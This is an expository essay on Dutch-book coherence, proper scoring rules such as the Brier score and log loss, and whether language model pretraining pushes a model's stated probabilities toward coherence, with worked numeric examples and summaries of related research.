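# Proper scoring rules and Dutch-book coherence of language model probabilities

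## Probabilities, sure-loss bets and scoring rules

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People increasingly use these models to make forecasts. A model asked how likely it is to rain in Boston tomorrow may answer 60%, and may answer 60% again when asked in a separate conversation how likely Boston is to stay dry. These answers are inconsistent because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

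There is some reason to expect that training penalizes a language model for giving contradictory probabilities. Language models are trained to minimize the log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. A theorem about proper scoring rules shows that any contradictory set of forecasts scores worse than some consistent set, however events turn out. But the log loss affects only the forecasts it scores, and pretraining scores predictions of the next word in a document, which is very different from scoring pairs of answers about the weather. How much of the theorem carries over is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

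### Coherence and the Dutch book

Take a finite list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. An event is any set of these outcomes. A probability function P gives every event a number and obeys three axioms:

- P(E) ≥ 0 for every event E.
- P(E) = 1 if E is certain to happen.
- P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F) if E and F cannot both happen.

Because exactly one of E and not-E must happen, P(E) + P(not-E) = 1. In practice, a forecaster assigns probabilities to only a few of the possible events. Those probabilities are coherent if there is a single probability function that gives all of them, and incoherent otherwise.

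In 1931, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a betting test for this. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, translates the original definition: a person evaluates probabilities consistently if no competitor can choose stakes on the events so that the competitor gains in every case. A bet on an event E with stake S costs p × S and pays S if E happens, where p is the forecaster's stated probability of E. The forecaster has to trade at that price as buyer or seller, whichever the competitor prefers. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem is that stated probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

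The model gives 60% to both rain and dry weather, so the competitor sells it a bet on each, with a stake of 50 cents per bet. At the model's prices each bet costs 30 cents, and the competitor collects 60 cents. Exactly one bet wins and pays out 50 cents, so the competitor makes a profit of 10 cents on a total stake of one dollar, whether or not it rains.

The economist Isaiah Andrews and a co-author turned this game into a measuring instrument. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the arbitrage profit as the most a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake:

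L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative when the competitor sells), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if not. With both stakes at −½, the profit if it rains is −½(1 − 0.6) − ½(0 − 0.6) = 0.1, and the profit if it stays dry is the same. No other choice of stakes guarantees a larger profit. Andrews and Sarkar show that L(p) also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any one number. The nearest coherent answer to 60/60 is 50/50, which changes each probability by 0.1.

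One half of the theorem follows from expected profit. If the prices come from a single probability function, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that function. So does any package of bets, which means no package can make money in every outcome. The other half uses geometry. The coherent sets of numbers form a convex region (any average of two coherent sets is also coherent), so a flat boundary can separate the region from any point outside it. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the competitor's stakes.

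A set of probabilities can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. Mundici uses football to show how a competition's rules limit the possible outcomes. In the same setting, suppose a model gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup, Spain 40% and France 30%. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, but all three together are not, because at most one team can win and they add up to 120%. A competitor who sells a bet on each team at these probabilities, with each bet paying a third of a unit if that team wins, collects 0.4 units and pays out at most 0.333. Adding events to a list can therefore raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it.

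Philosophers have argued for decades about what a Dutch book proves. The usual argument treats exposure to a sure loss as a mark of irrationality. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections, the simplest being that a person can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts another of Hájek's arguments under the name "Czech Book": anyone open to a sure loss from a set of bets is equally open to a sure gain from the same bets reversed. The second axiom is also demanding, since it requires full confidence in every logical truth, including those too complicated for anyone to recognize. These objections weaken the claim that incoherent people are irrational. They matter much less when a Dutch book is used to test whether a list of probabilities is coherent, which doesn't require anyone to bet.

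### Proper scoring rules

Bets can test a set of forecasts before the outcomes are known. A scoring rule grades forecasts afterwards by assigning a penalty S(p, y) to a forecast p when the outcome is y. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first search, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

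Brier's rule, now called the Brier score, is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the real probability is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. The absolute distance |p − y| is not a proper rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

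The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, an outcome forecast at 60% costs 0.51 and an outcome forecast at 1% costs 4.6. The penalty for an outcome forecast at zero is infinite. Write q for the real distribution over outcomes and p for the reported one. The extra expected penalty for reporting p instead of q is

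Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ × [−log(pᵢ / qᵢ)]
≥ Σ qᵢ × (1 − pᵢ / qᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ ≥ 0

with sums over the outcomes that have qᵢ > 0. The second line uses the fact that −log x is at least 1 − x, with equality only at x = 1. So the extra penalty is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ, and the log loss is strictly proper. Statisticians know the quantity on the first line as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimizing the log loss over a body of data is the same thing as maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a statistical model.

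The last step of the proof implicitly assumes that the reported probabilities sum to at most 1. Without this condition, a forecaster could give every outcome a probability of 100% and receive no penalty. For a yes-or-no question, the usual remedy is to set the penalty to −log p if the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no, where p is the reported probability of yes. For a question with many possible outcomes, some other constraint has to ensure that the probabilities sum to 1.

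### Coherent, calibrated and accurate

A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate or uninformative. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, because a probability function can put all its weight on one outcome, but the log loss will almost surely be infinite. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a coherent but uninformative system that sorts items under three labels and assigns probability 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to its negation, whatever the item.

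Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can achieve this easily. A model that answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The calibration also holds only for that set of 1,000 questions. On the 300 that the model got wrong, its confidence was far too high. A model can also pass a calibration test while giving high confidence to two mutually exclusive answers.

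A forecaster can be accurate and still incoherent. If one forecaster gives 99% to rain and 2% to dry weather, those probabilities sum to 101%, which violates the axioms of probability. Yet if it rains, that forecaster gets a far better Brier score than one who gave 50% to each. Coherence can be tested even on questions that nobody can yet answer, because the test requires only the forecasts and the logical relations among the events, while measuring calibration and accuracy requires outcomes.

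### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any string of tokens, the network computes a score for each token that might come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, as the log loss requires. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text. At each position, the loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The result is a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on example conversations and through reinforcement learning. In one common form of reinforcement learning, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the algorithm adjusts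 the parameters to make answers with higher predicted ratings more likely. This replaces the log loss with a reward, so an argument from proper scoring rules applies most directly to base models.

All these probabilities attach to tokens. Nothing in the network is labelled as the probability of rain, and researchers have to extract one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the methods into three groups:

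- Token probabilities. The researcher gives the model a statement, asks "True or False?", and reads off the probability of "True", usually divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".
- A stated number. The researcher asks the model how confident it is, and takes the reply, say "75%", at face value.
- Repeated sampling. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, the elicited probability is about 95%.

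Token probabilities, sampled frequencies and stated numbers each have problems as measures of a model's confidence. A model can agree by producing "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of any one token understates its agreement. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) handles this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and dividing by the total for all the ways of assenting or dissenting. Keeling and Street doubt that such repairs can succeed, partly because it is unclear how to treat "probably", and partly because two wordings of the same question yield different token probabilities. Sampled frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting by which the softmax divides the model's scores. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, though the model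 is the same. A stated number is itself sampled text, so it may differ on the next run.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items. Token probabilities for the same answer can also vary with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers that five open models had given on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

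The choice of method can also determine the result of a coherence test in advance. Dividing by the total for "True" and "False" makes the probabilities of those two answers to one prompt add up to 1, so only a second prompt, about the opposite event, can reveal that a model gives 60% to both the event and its opposite. Sampling has the same effect for rival answers to one question. Matta and colleagues found that the sum of one model's confidences in its different answers differed from 1 by about 5 on average with stated numbers and by about 4 with token probabilities. Sampling gave an error of zero, as it would for any model, because shares of a count always add up to 1. A finding of coherence or incoherence therefore applies to a model together with the method used to question it.

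### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Hofweber and colleagues argue that it makes sense to hold some language models to the probability axioms, but not others. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a purely pretrained model are judged by how well they help to predict the training text, which is full of contradictions. A base model that has learned its text properly might well give more than 50% to both a statement and its negation without breaking any rule that applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such a model arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. In their view, training for truthfulness makes the axioms apply, because the model's states then aim at truth, and incoherent probabilities are a poor way to pursue it. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true,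 even when it is false.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have degrees of belief, the three methods may fail to track them.

Neither argument settles whether training pushes a model toward coherence. We can test whether a model is coherent even if it has no duty to be, and the test doesn't have to assume that the model has beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect beliefs. Matta and colleagues use a coherent set of beliefs only as a standard of comparison, and observe that a violation disqualifies the outputs for anyone who needs real probabilities, whether the fault lies in the model or in the measurement. It does seem fair to limit testing to one fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster. Andrews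 (2026) recommends this in *Revealed Rationality* because it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

Incoherence matters in practice because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, users may simply trust that a model's forecasts come from one consistent picture of the world. Of the two people who asked about Boston, one leaves the picnic blanket at home because the model gave a 60% chance of rain, and the other packs it because the model gave a 60% chance of no rain. These chances should add up to 100%, so the model has given at least one person a wrong number.

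## Why a proper scoring rule penalizes incoherent forecasts

Suppose someone grades the two Boston forecasts with the Brier score and adds up the penalties. If it rains, the penalty is 0.16 for the 60% forecast of rain and 0.36 for the 60% forecast of dry weather, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two penalties are swapped and the total is again 0.52. Forecasts of 50% and 50% would have had a total penalty of 0.50 either way, so the model could have scored better without knowing anything more about the weather.

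One forecast dominates another if it gets a better score in every possible outcome, as 50/50 does here. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that every incoherent forecast has this weakness. Their theorem covers any finite list of events. A forecast is the whole list of stated probabilities, and its penalty is the sum of the scores on the individual events. The scoring rule has to be strictly proper and continuous, which means that a small change in a probability never makes the score jump. Under these conditions:

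- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, any different forecast has a higher penalty in at least one outcome.

According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, de Finetti defined coherence in two ways, as freedom from sure loss and as freedom from domination under the Brier score, and showed that they are equivalent. Predd and colleagues later showed that the equivalence holds for any continuous, strictly proper rule.

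### The nearest coherent forecast

The proof is simplest for the Brier score. A forecast can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the stated probabilities, so the answers about Boston are (0.6, 0.6). An outcome is also a point, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that does not, so rain is (1, 0) and dry weather is (0, 1). The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. For Boston they form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and in general they form the same convex region used in the proof of de Finetti's betting theorem.

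Take an incoherent forecast f, and let g be the nearest point in the coherent region. For any outcome v, the lines from g to f and from g to v meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from g toward v would stay inside the region and end closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. With an angle that wide, the sides of the triangle satisfy

|f − v|² ≥ |g − v|² + |f − g|²

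The left side is the penalty for f, and the first term on the right is the penalty for g. Replacing f with g therefore lowers the penalty by at least |f − g|², whichever outcome occurs. The nearest coherent forecast to 60/60 is 50/50, and the squared distance between them is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the reduction in the Boston example.

In some outcomes the saving is larger than this minimum. Predd and colleagues consider a forecast of 95% for one event and 55% for another, where the first cannot happen without the second. For example, a model might give Brazil a 95% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 55% chance of reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both, at a squared distance of 0.08.

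| What happens | Penalty for 95/55 | Penalty for 75/75 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil wins the final | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Brazil loses the final | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Brazil misses the final | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Coherent forecasts other than the nearest one can also dominate. Predd and colleagues use 60% and 90%, which also scores better than 95% and 55% in all three cases.

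Strict propriety implies the other half of the theorem, that no forecast dominates a coherent one. A coherent forecast comes from some probability function, and under that function every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. A forecast that dominated it would have a lower penalty in every outcome, and so a lower expected penalty, which is a contradiction.

For the log loss, the proof needs a different measure of how far apart two forecasts are. Suppose the real probability of an event is y and the forecaster reports x. The expected penalty is a straight line in y. The lowest achievable expected penalty, which comes from reporting y itself, is a curve that touches this line at y = x and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the curve is a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score the gap is (y − x)², and for the log loss it is

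y log(y / x) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a yes-or-no question. Write d(y, x) for the sum of these gaps over all the events. If g is now the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence d(g, f), a short step from g toward any outcome cannot reduce that divergence, and calculus turns this fact into the same kind of inequality as before:

d(v, f) ≥ d(v, g) + d(g, f)

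Since d(v, f) is the total log loss of f when v happens, g's loss is again lower than f's by at least a fixed amount, d(g, f), whichever v happens. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the theorem in this form and propose d(g, f) as a measure of incoherence.

Forecasts of 0% and 100% need separate treatment because the log loss can be infinite. Suppose a model gives 100% to rain and 20% to dry weather. Its loss is 0.223 if it rains and infinite if it doesn't. Changing the second number to 0% makes the forecast coherent and reduces the loss on a rainy day to zero, but the loss on a dry day is still infinite. Predd and colleagues avoid this by moving a little probability to the outcome that was given 0%. A forecast of 95% rain and 5% dry has a loss of 0.103 if it rains and 5.99 if it stays dry, both lower than the original forecast's losses.

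A forecaster can also gain by removing only some contradictions. This is useful because checking a long list of logically related events for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers larger convex regions that contain all the coherent forecasts, such as the region where the probabilities of each event and its negation add up to 100% but other contradictions may remain. Moving a forecast from outside such a region to the region's nearest point still improves the total Brier score in every outcome, by the same argument about angles.

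### From scores to bets

Under the log loss, if it rains, the 60% forecast for rain has a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.511, and the 60% forecast for dry weather has a loss of −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.916. The total is 1.427 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and it is the same if the day is dry. Forecasting 50% for each gives a total loss of 2 × 0.693 = 1.386 nats, which is 0.041 nats lower whether or not it rains.

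The same number appears as the profit in a betting game. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat stated probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading algorithm that Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ makes a profit of log p′ − log p if the statement is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The log-market arbitrage score, which they use to grade models' forecasts of future events, is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

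Against 60/60, the trader's best move is to bring both prices down to 50%. If it rains, the trader loses log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.182 on the rain market and gains log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.223 on the dry-weather market. The profit is 0.041, and it is the same if the day stays dry. It has to match the saving in log loss because each payment is the old log loss minus the new one. For an event with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability q, Paleka and colleagues derive the score exactly:

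−2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

With p = q = 0.6, this gives 0.041.

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, give the general result for market makers that set prices with a convex cost function. The largest profit a trader can guarantee equals the divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent prices, and the trader earns it by moving the market to those coherent prices. The projection in the domination proof therefore also gives the trade with the largest guaranteed profit.

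Kroer and colleagues use a basketball tournament to show how separate markets can conflict. One market covers the number of games Duke will win, and another covers the number Cornell will win. Prices are set by a softmax, so the prices within each market always add up to 100%. But Duke and Cornell would meet in the fifth round if both got that far, so at most one of them can win five games. If both markets give a 60% chance of at least five wins, a trader can make a sure profit even though each market is coherent by itself.

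The profit of 0.041 is smaller than the arbitrage profit of 0.1 for the same two forecasts because the trading terms differ. In de Finetti's game, the price stays at 60% however much the competitor bets, and the arbitrage measure divides the profit by the total stake. A logarithmic market maker moves the price with every trade, so each further bet earns less. Both measures are zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, but they can rank contradictions differently. Paleka and colleagues compare forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation with forecasts of 89% and 1%. Each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%, and each has an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the log-market score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second because log loss penalizes errors near certainty heavily.

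### What the theorem requires

The events can have different weights, because Predd and colleagues allow a different strictly proper rule for each event, and a strictly proper rule multiplied by a positive weight is still strictly proper. Suppose the log loss on the rain forecast counts three times as much as the loss on the dry-weather forecast. The total loss for 60/60 is 2.449 if it rains and 3.260 if it stays dry. The coherent forecast 55/45 still dominates it, with losses of 2.391 and 3.194, but 50/50 no longer does, because its loss is 2.773 if it rains. The weights affect which coherent forecasts dominate, but at least one always does as long as the weights are positive.

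The guarantee fails if the grader gives the dry-weather forecast a weight of zero. The only way to reduce the penalty on a rainy day is then to state more than 60% for rain, which increases the penalty on a dry day, so no forecast dominates 60/60. The coherent pair 60/40 gets the same score as 60/60, but so does 60/99. With a very small positive weight, 60/60 is still dominated, but only slightly. At a weight of one thousandth, the largest guaranteed reduction in the penalty falls from 0.041 nats to about 0.00008.

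The recorded outcomes must also obey the logical relations among the events. If a careless weather log marks 40% of days as rainy only, 40% as dry only and 20% as both, each label applies to 60% of days, and the best possible forecast of the log's entries gives each label a probability of 60%. That forecast is incoherent for the weather, since a day can't be both rainy and dry, but coherent for a log that allows both labels.

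The way the grader combines the two scores also matters. If only the better score counts, a 60/60 forecast receives a penalty of 0.511 whatever the weather, which is lower than the 0.693 for 50/50. Adding the scores prevents a forecaster from benefiting from one answer while ignoring the penalty for the other.

Domination guarantees a lower total penalty, but not a lower penalty on each forecast. If it rains, correcting the rain forecast from 60% to 50% raises its penalty from 0.511 to 0.693, so anyone who cares only about that forecast would have been better off without the correction. The total still falls because the penalty on the dry-weather forecast drops by more, from 0.916 to 0.693.

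The theorem shows that incoherent probabilities need fixing, but a dominating forecast isn't necessarily the one that the evidence supports. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses a man who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but gives 20% to both heads and tails. His Brier penalty is 0.68 either way. A 50/50 forecast dominates his, with a penalty of 0.50, but the philosopher James Joyce points out that he should say 20% heads and 80% tails, which matches what he knows about the coin. That forecast doesn't dominate his, because its penalty is 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but its expected penalty is only 0.32 because tails is much more likely.

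### Weaker conditions

Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, showed that the penalty can be any function of the whole forecast and the outcome, not just a sum of separate scores, as long as it is strictly proper and varies continuously over the coherent forecasts. Strictly proper here means that someone with coherent probabilities must expect a worse score from any other report, including an incoherent one. The rule that counts only the better of two scores fails this test, because someone who believes 50/50 expects a penalty of 0.693 for reporting 50/50 and only 0.511 for reporting 60/60.

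Predd and colleagues left open what happens when a scoring rule has jumps, a question Pruss answered in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021). The scores of each coherent forecast can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each outcome, where higher scores are better. Under a continuous rule, these points form an unbroken curve or surface. A jump can leave a gap, and an incoherent forecast can be undominated if its scores fall in that gap.

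In Pruss's example there are two outcomes, and the scores of coherent forecasts lie on two arcs with a gap between them. Every coherent forecast scores at most 0.71 in at least one outcome. An incoherent forecast could score 1.2 in both outcomes without violating strict propriety, and no coherent forecast would beat it in both. For rules with finite scores, Pruss proved that every incoherent forecast is dominated by a coherent one exactly when the side of the graph facing better scores has no such gaps. Infinite scores require a further condition on limits.

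Incoherent forecasts can still be dominated when a scoring rule is discontinuous. For example, a rule might add an extra penalty whenever a forecaster gave 0% to the outcome that happened. Every incoherent forecast is still dominated under this rule, because there is always a dominating forecast that contains no zeros and so avoids the extra penalty. The log loss is continuous and doesn't need Pruss's weaker condition, but his results show that domination depends mostly on strict propriety.

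### Norton's circularity objection

Philosophers have used the domination theorem to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, calls this circular because the choice of scoring rule already contains the conclusion. If the exponent in the Brier score is changed from 2 to 3, and exactly one of three teams will win a tournament, a forecaster who gives each team a one-third chance gets a penalty of 0.370 whoever wins. A forecaster who gives each team 41%, for a total of 123%, gets 0.343 whoever wins, so this incoherent forecast dominates the coherent one.

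Norton shows that with three or more outcomes, the result no longer holds even if the exponent is 1.99 or 2.01 instead of 2. With an exponent of 4 and 28 possible outcomes, the best-scoring equal forecasts are 25% each, which add up to 700%. Strictly proper rules avoid this because they are "engineered to favor probabilities".

Joyce offers an independent reason for using proper scoring rules. Everyone agrees on a probability of 1/6 for each face of a fair die, so a reasonable scoring rule should at least not rule out coherent forecasts. He adds that a forecast should have the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from its own probabilities. Norton replies that these demands sound modest but already exclude every alternative to probabilities. He also questions whether scores should be added. Five penalties of 0.1 have the same total as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46, but the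 idea of accuracy alone doesn't show that the two sets are equally bad.

This is a serious objection to the claim that accuracy by itself makes coherence rational, but it has much less force against a claim about what a particular training method rewards. Norton accepts strictly proper rules for grading predictions against observed frequencies, which obey the probability axioms automatically. Developers have already chosen the log loss for pretraining, so nobody has to defend it as the one true measure of accuracy. If they used the cubed rule instead, a trained model could well give each of three evenly matched teams 41%, even if it was trained well. But an algorithm that fully minimized the total log loss over a set of related forecasts could not settle on an incoherent one while a coherent alternative was available, because the dominating forecast would have a lower average loss on any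 data.

Anyone who gives this reply abandons the claim that reason requires coherence. The argument then also depends on which forecasts the training loss scores together, and Dragonevskiy notes that the pretraining loss never scores one proposition across two contexts.

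## What the pretraining loss scores and what it leaves out

The domination theorem assumes a strictly proper score, a list of events scored together, and outcomes that respect the logical relations among those events. Pretraining meets these conditions for one kind of event, the appearance of a particular token at a particular place in a text. Rain in Boston is a different kind of event, and it affects the loss only through what people write about the weather.

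### Probabilities of strings

A language model gives a probability to a whole string of tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. This is the chain rule:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At every step, the softmax divides all the probability of the text so far among its possible continuations, so the probabilities of all complete documents sum to 1. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention one exception, a model that puts some probability on text that never ends. Common language models meet known conditions that rule this out.

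Any event in the text, such as "the next word is *yes*", corresponds to a set of strings, and its probability is the sum of those strings' probabilities. These sums obey the probability axioms, so nobody can make a Dutch book against a model's probabilities for text. This coherence doesn't depend on training, because a network with random parameters also ends in a softmax.

The log loss is strictly proper for whole strings as well as for single tokens. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng et al., 2024) shows that the expected total is lowest only when every next-token distribution matches the data. The paper adds that the log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what occurred. A Brier score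 for a whole document would also need the probability of every other possible document, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ strings of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a base model gives 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No" after the text "Will it rain in Boston tomorrow?", and does the same after "Will it stay dry in Boston tomorrow?" These are predictions about how two different documents continue. Both documents may well continue with "Yes", so someone who bets against the model on the next token has no sure profit. The two 60% figures contradict each other only if someone interprets them as the probabilities of rain and of dry weather.

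The loss does score related statements together when they occur in the same document. If both questions appear in a text and its author answers them consistently 99% of the time, the first answer nearly determines the second. A model that still gives 50% to each answer has an average loss of 0.693 nats on the second answer, compared with 0.056 for a model that has learned the pattern. Separate documents provide no such signal. No law of logic connects a token in one with a token in another, since their authors may disagree or be writing about different days.

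### Tokens and propositions

The probability of a token can be very different from the probability that the resulting statement is true. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that a small open model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.55% after "A computer is not an". A computer is certainly not an airplane, but "airplane" has to share the probability with every other word that could complete the sentence.

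Restricting the answers to a short list removes this problem but not the others. Wagner and Abend discuss a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. Three different numbers could be the right probability for the token "heads":

- If the model should imitate text, the number is the share of writers who say "heads", which may be higher than 60% because people tend to mention heads first.
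- If the model should give the answer most likely to be correct, the number is 100%, since "heads" is always the better guess.
- If the model should report the chance of the event, the number is 60%.

Pretraining optimizes for the first of these. The first coincides with the third only if the text consists of faithful reports in which each outcome appears as often as it happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

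Richardson and colleagues express the same limit in logical terms. The log loss on a text is the penalty for a single conjunction, which states that each token was acceptable where it appeared. The formula does not include relations between predictions made after different prompts. To see whether models learn such relations anyway, they tested 12 base models with up to 14 billion parameters on pairs such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog", where exactly one completion should be acceptable. After the researchers adjusted the token probabilities for the number of plausible alternatives, the models did better than an uninformed guess on only 16% to 23% of the pairs.

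They also tested implications. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as acceptable as "dog". The share of such cases where a model beat the uninformed guess fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest. Larger models more often gave the specific word a higher probability than the general one, probably because people call a golden retriever a dog far more often than a mammal, and larger models match this habit more closely. The sentences are synthetic, and the adjustment is one of several possible, though the results changed little under different settings. If this explanation is correct, better text prediction can make token probabilities worse as probabilities of statements.

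### What a contradiction costs

The domination argument therefore applies to statements about the world only where the text matches the truth. In the most favorable case, both Boston questions appear in the corpus equally often and about the same days, and every answer is a true "Yes" or "No". Each answer token then correctly records the weather, and its loss is a proper score for the forecast.

Replacing 60/60 with 50/50 saves 0.041 nats per pair of answers whatever the weather, or about 0.020 nats per answer. If such answers make up one token in a million, the average loss falls by

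0.020 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token

A side effect that raised the loss by 0.00002 nats on one token in a thousand would cancel this gain. Training could still correct the contradiction. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain ten million of these answers, which is plenty to learn from if the network can correct them without disturbing its other predictions. But the network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, and losing this correction to a competing one would barely raise the loss.

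Most of the available reduction in loss also comes from accuracy rather than coherence. If it rains on 30% of days, moving from 60% for rain and 60% for dry to the correct 30% and 70% lowers the loss by 0.10 nats per answer on average, five times as much as moving to 50% for each. A model that learns how often it rains and how often it stays dry becomes coherent without any comparison between the two answers. Where the corpus contains too little evidence to learn these frequencies, training on it also does little to make the answers agree.

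The guaranteed saving shrinks further if one question appears in the corpus much more often than the other, and disappears if one never appears.

### Gains that training should find

Pretraining puts much more pressure on a fault that one simple rule can correct across many questions. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to each of a large and varied set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Assigning 60% instead reduces the average loss on those answers from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. If one token in a thousand has this fault, the reduction averaged over all tokens is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, roughly a thousand times the reduction in the Boston case.

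In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. A post-processing function replaces each stated probability with another number without using any information about the question. For example, if events given 70% happen 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the expected loss for that group. If they happen 70% of the time, no replacement lowers it, because the rule is strictly proper.

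A model is called locally loss-optimal for a family of corrections if no correction in that family lowers its loss. Such a model may still be far from the best possible one.

A network cannot easily compute every post-processing function, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual corrections, in which similar probabilities receive similar adjustments. For the Brier score, let G be the largest reduction in expected loss that such a correction can achieve. Let E be the smooth calibration error, the strongest correlation between the forecast errors and any gradually varying function of the stated probability. Then

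E² ≤ G ≤ 2E

A model is nearly calibrated if and only if it has little left to gain from these corrections. Similar bounds hold for the log loss.

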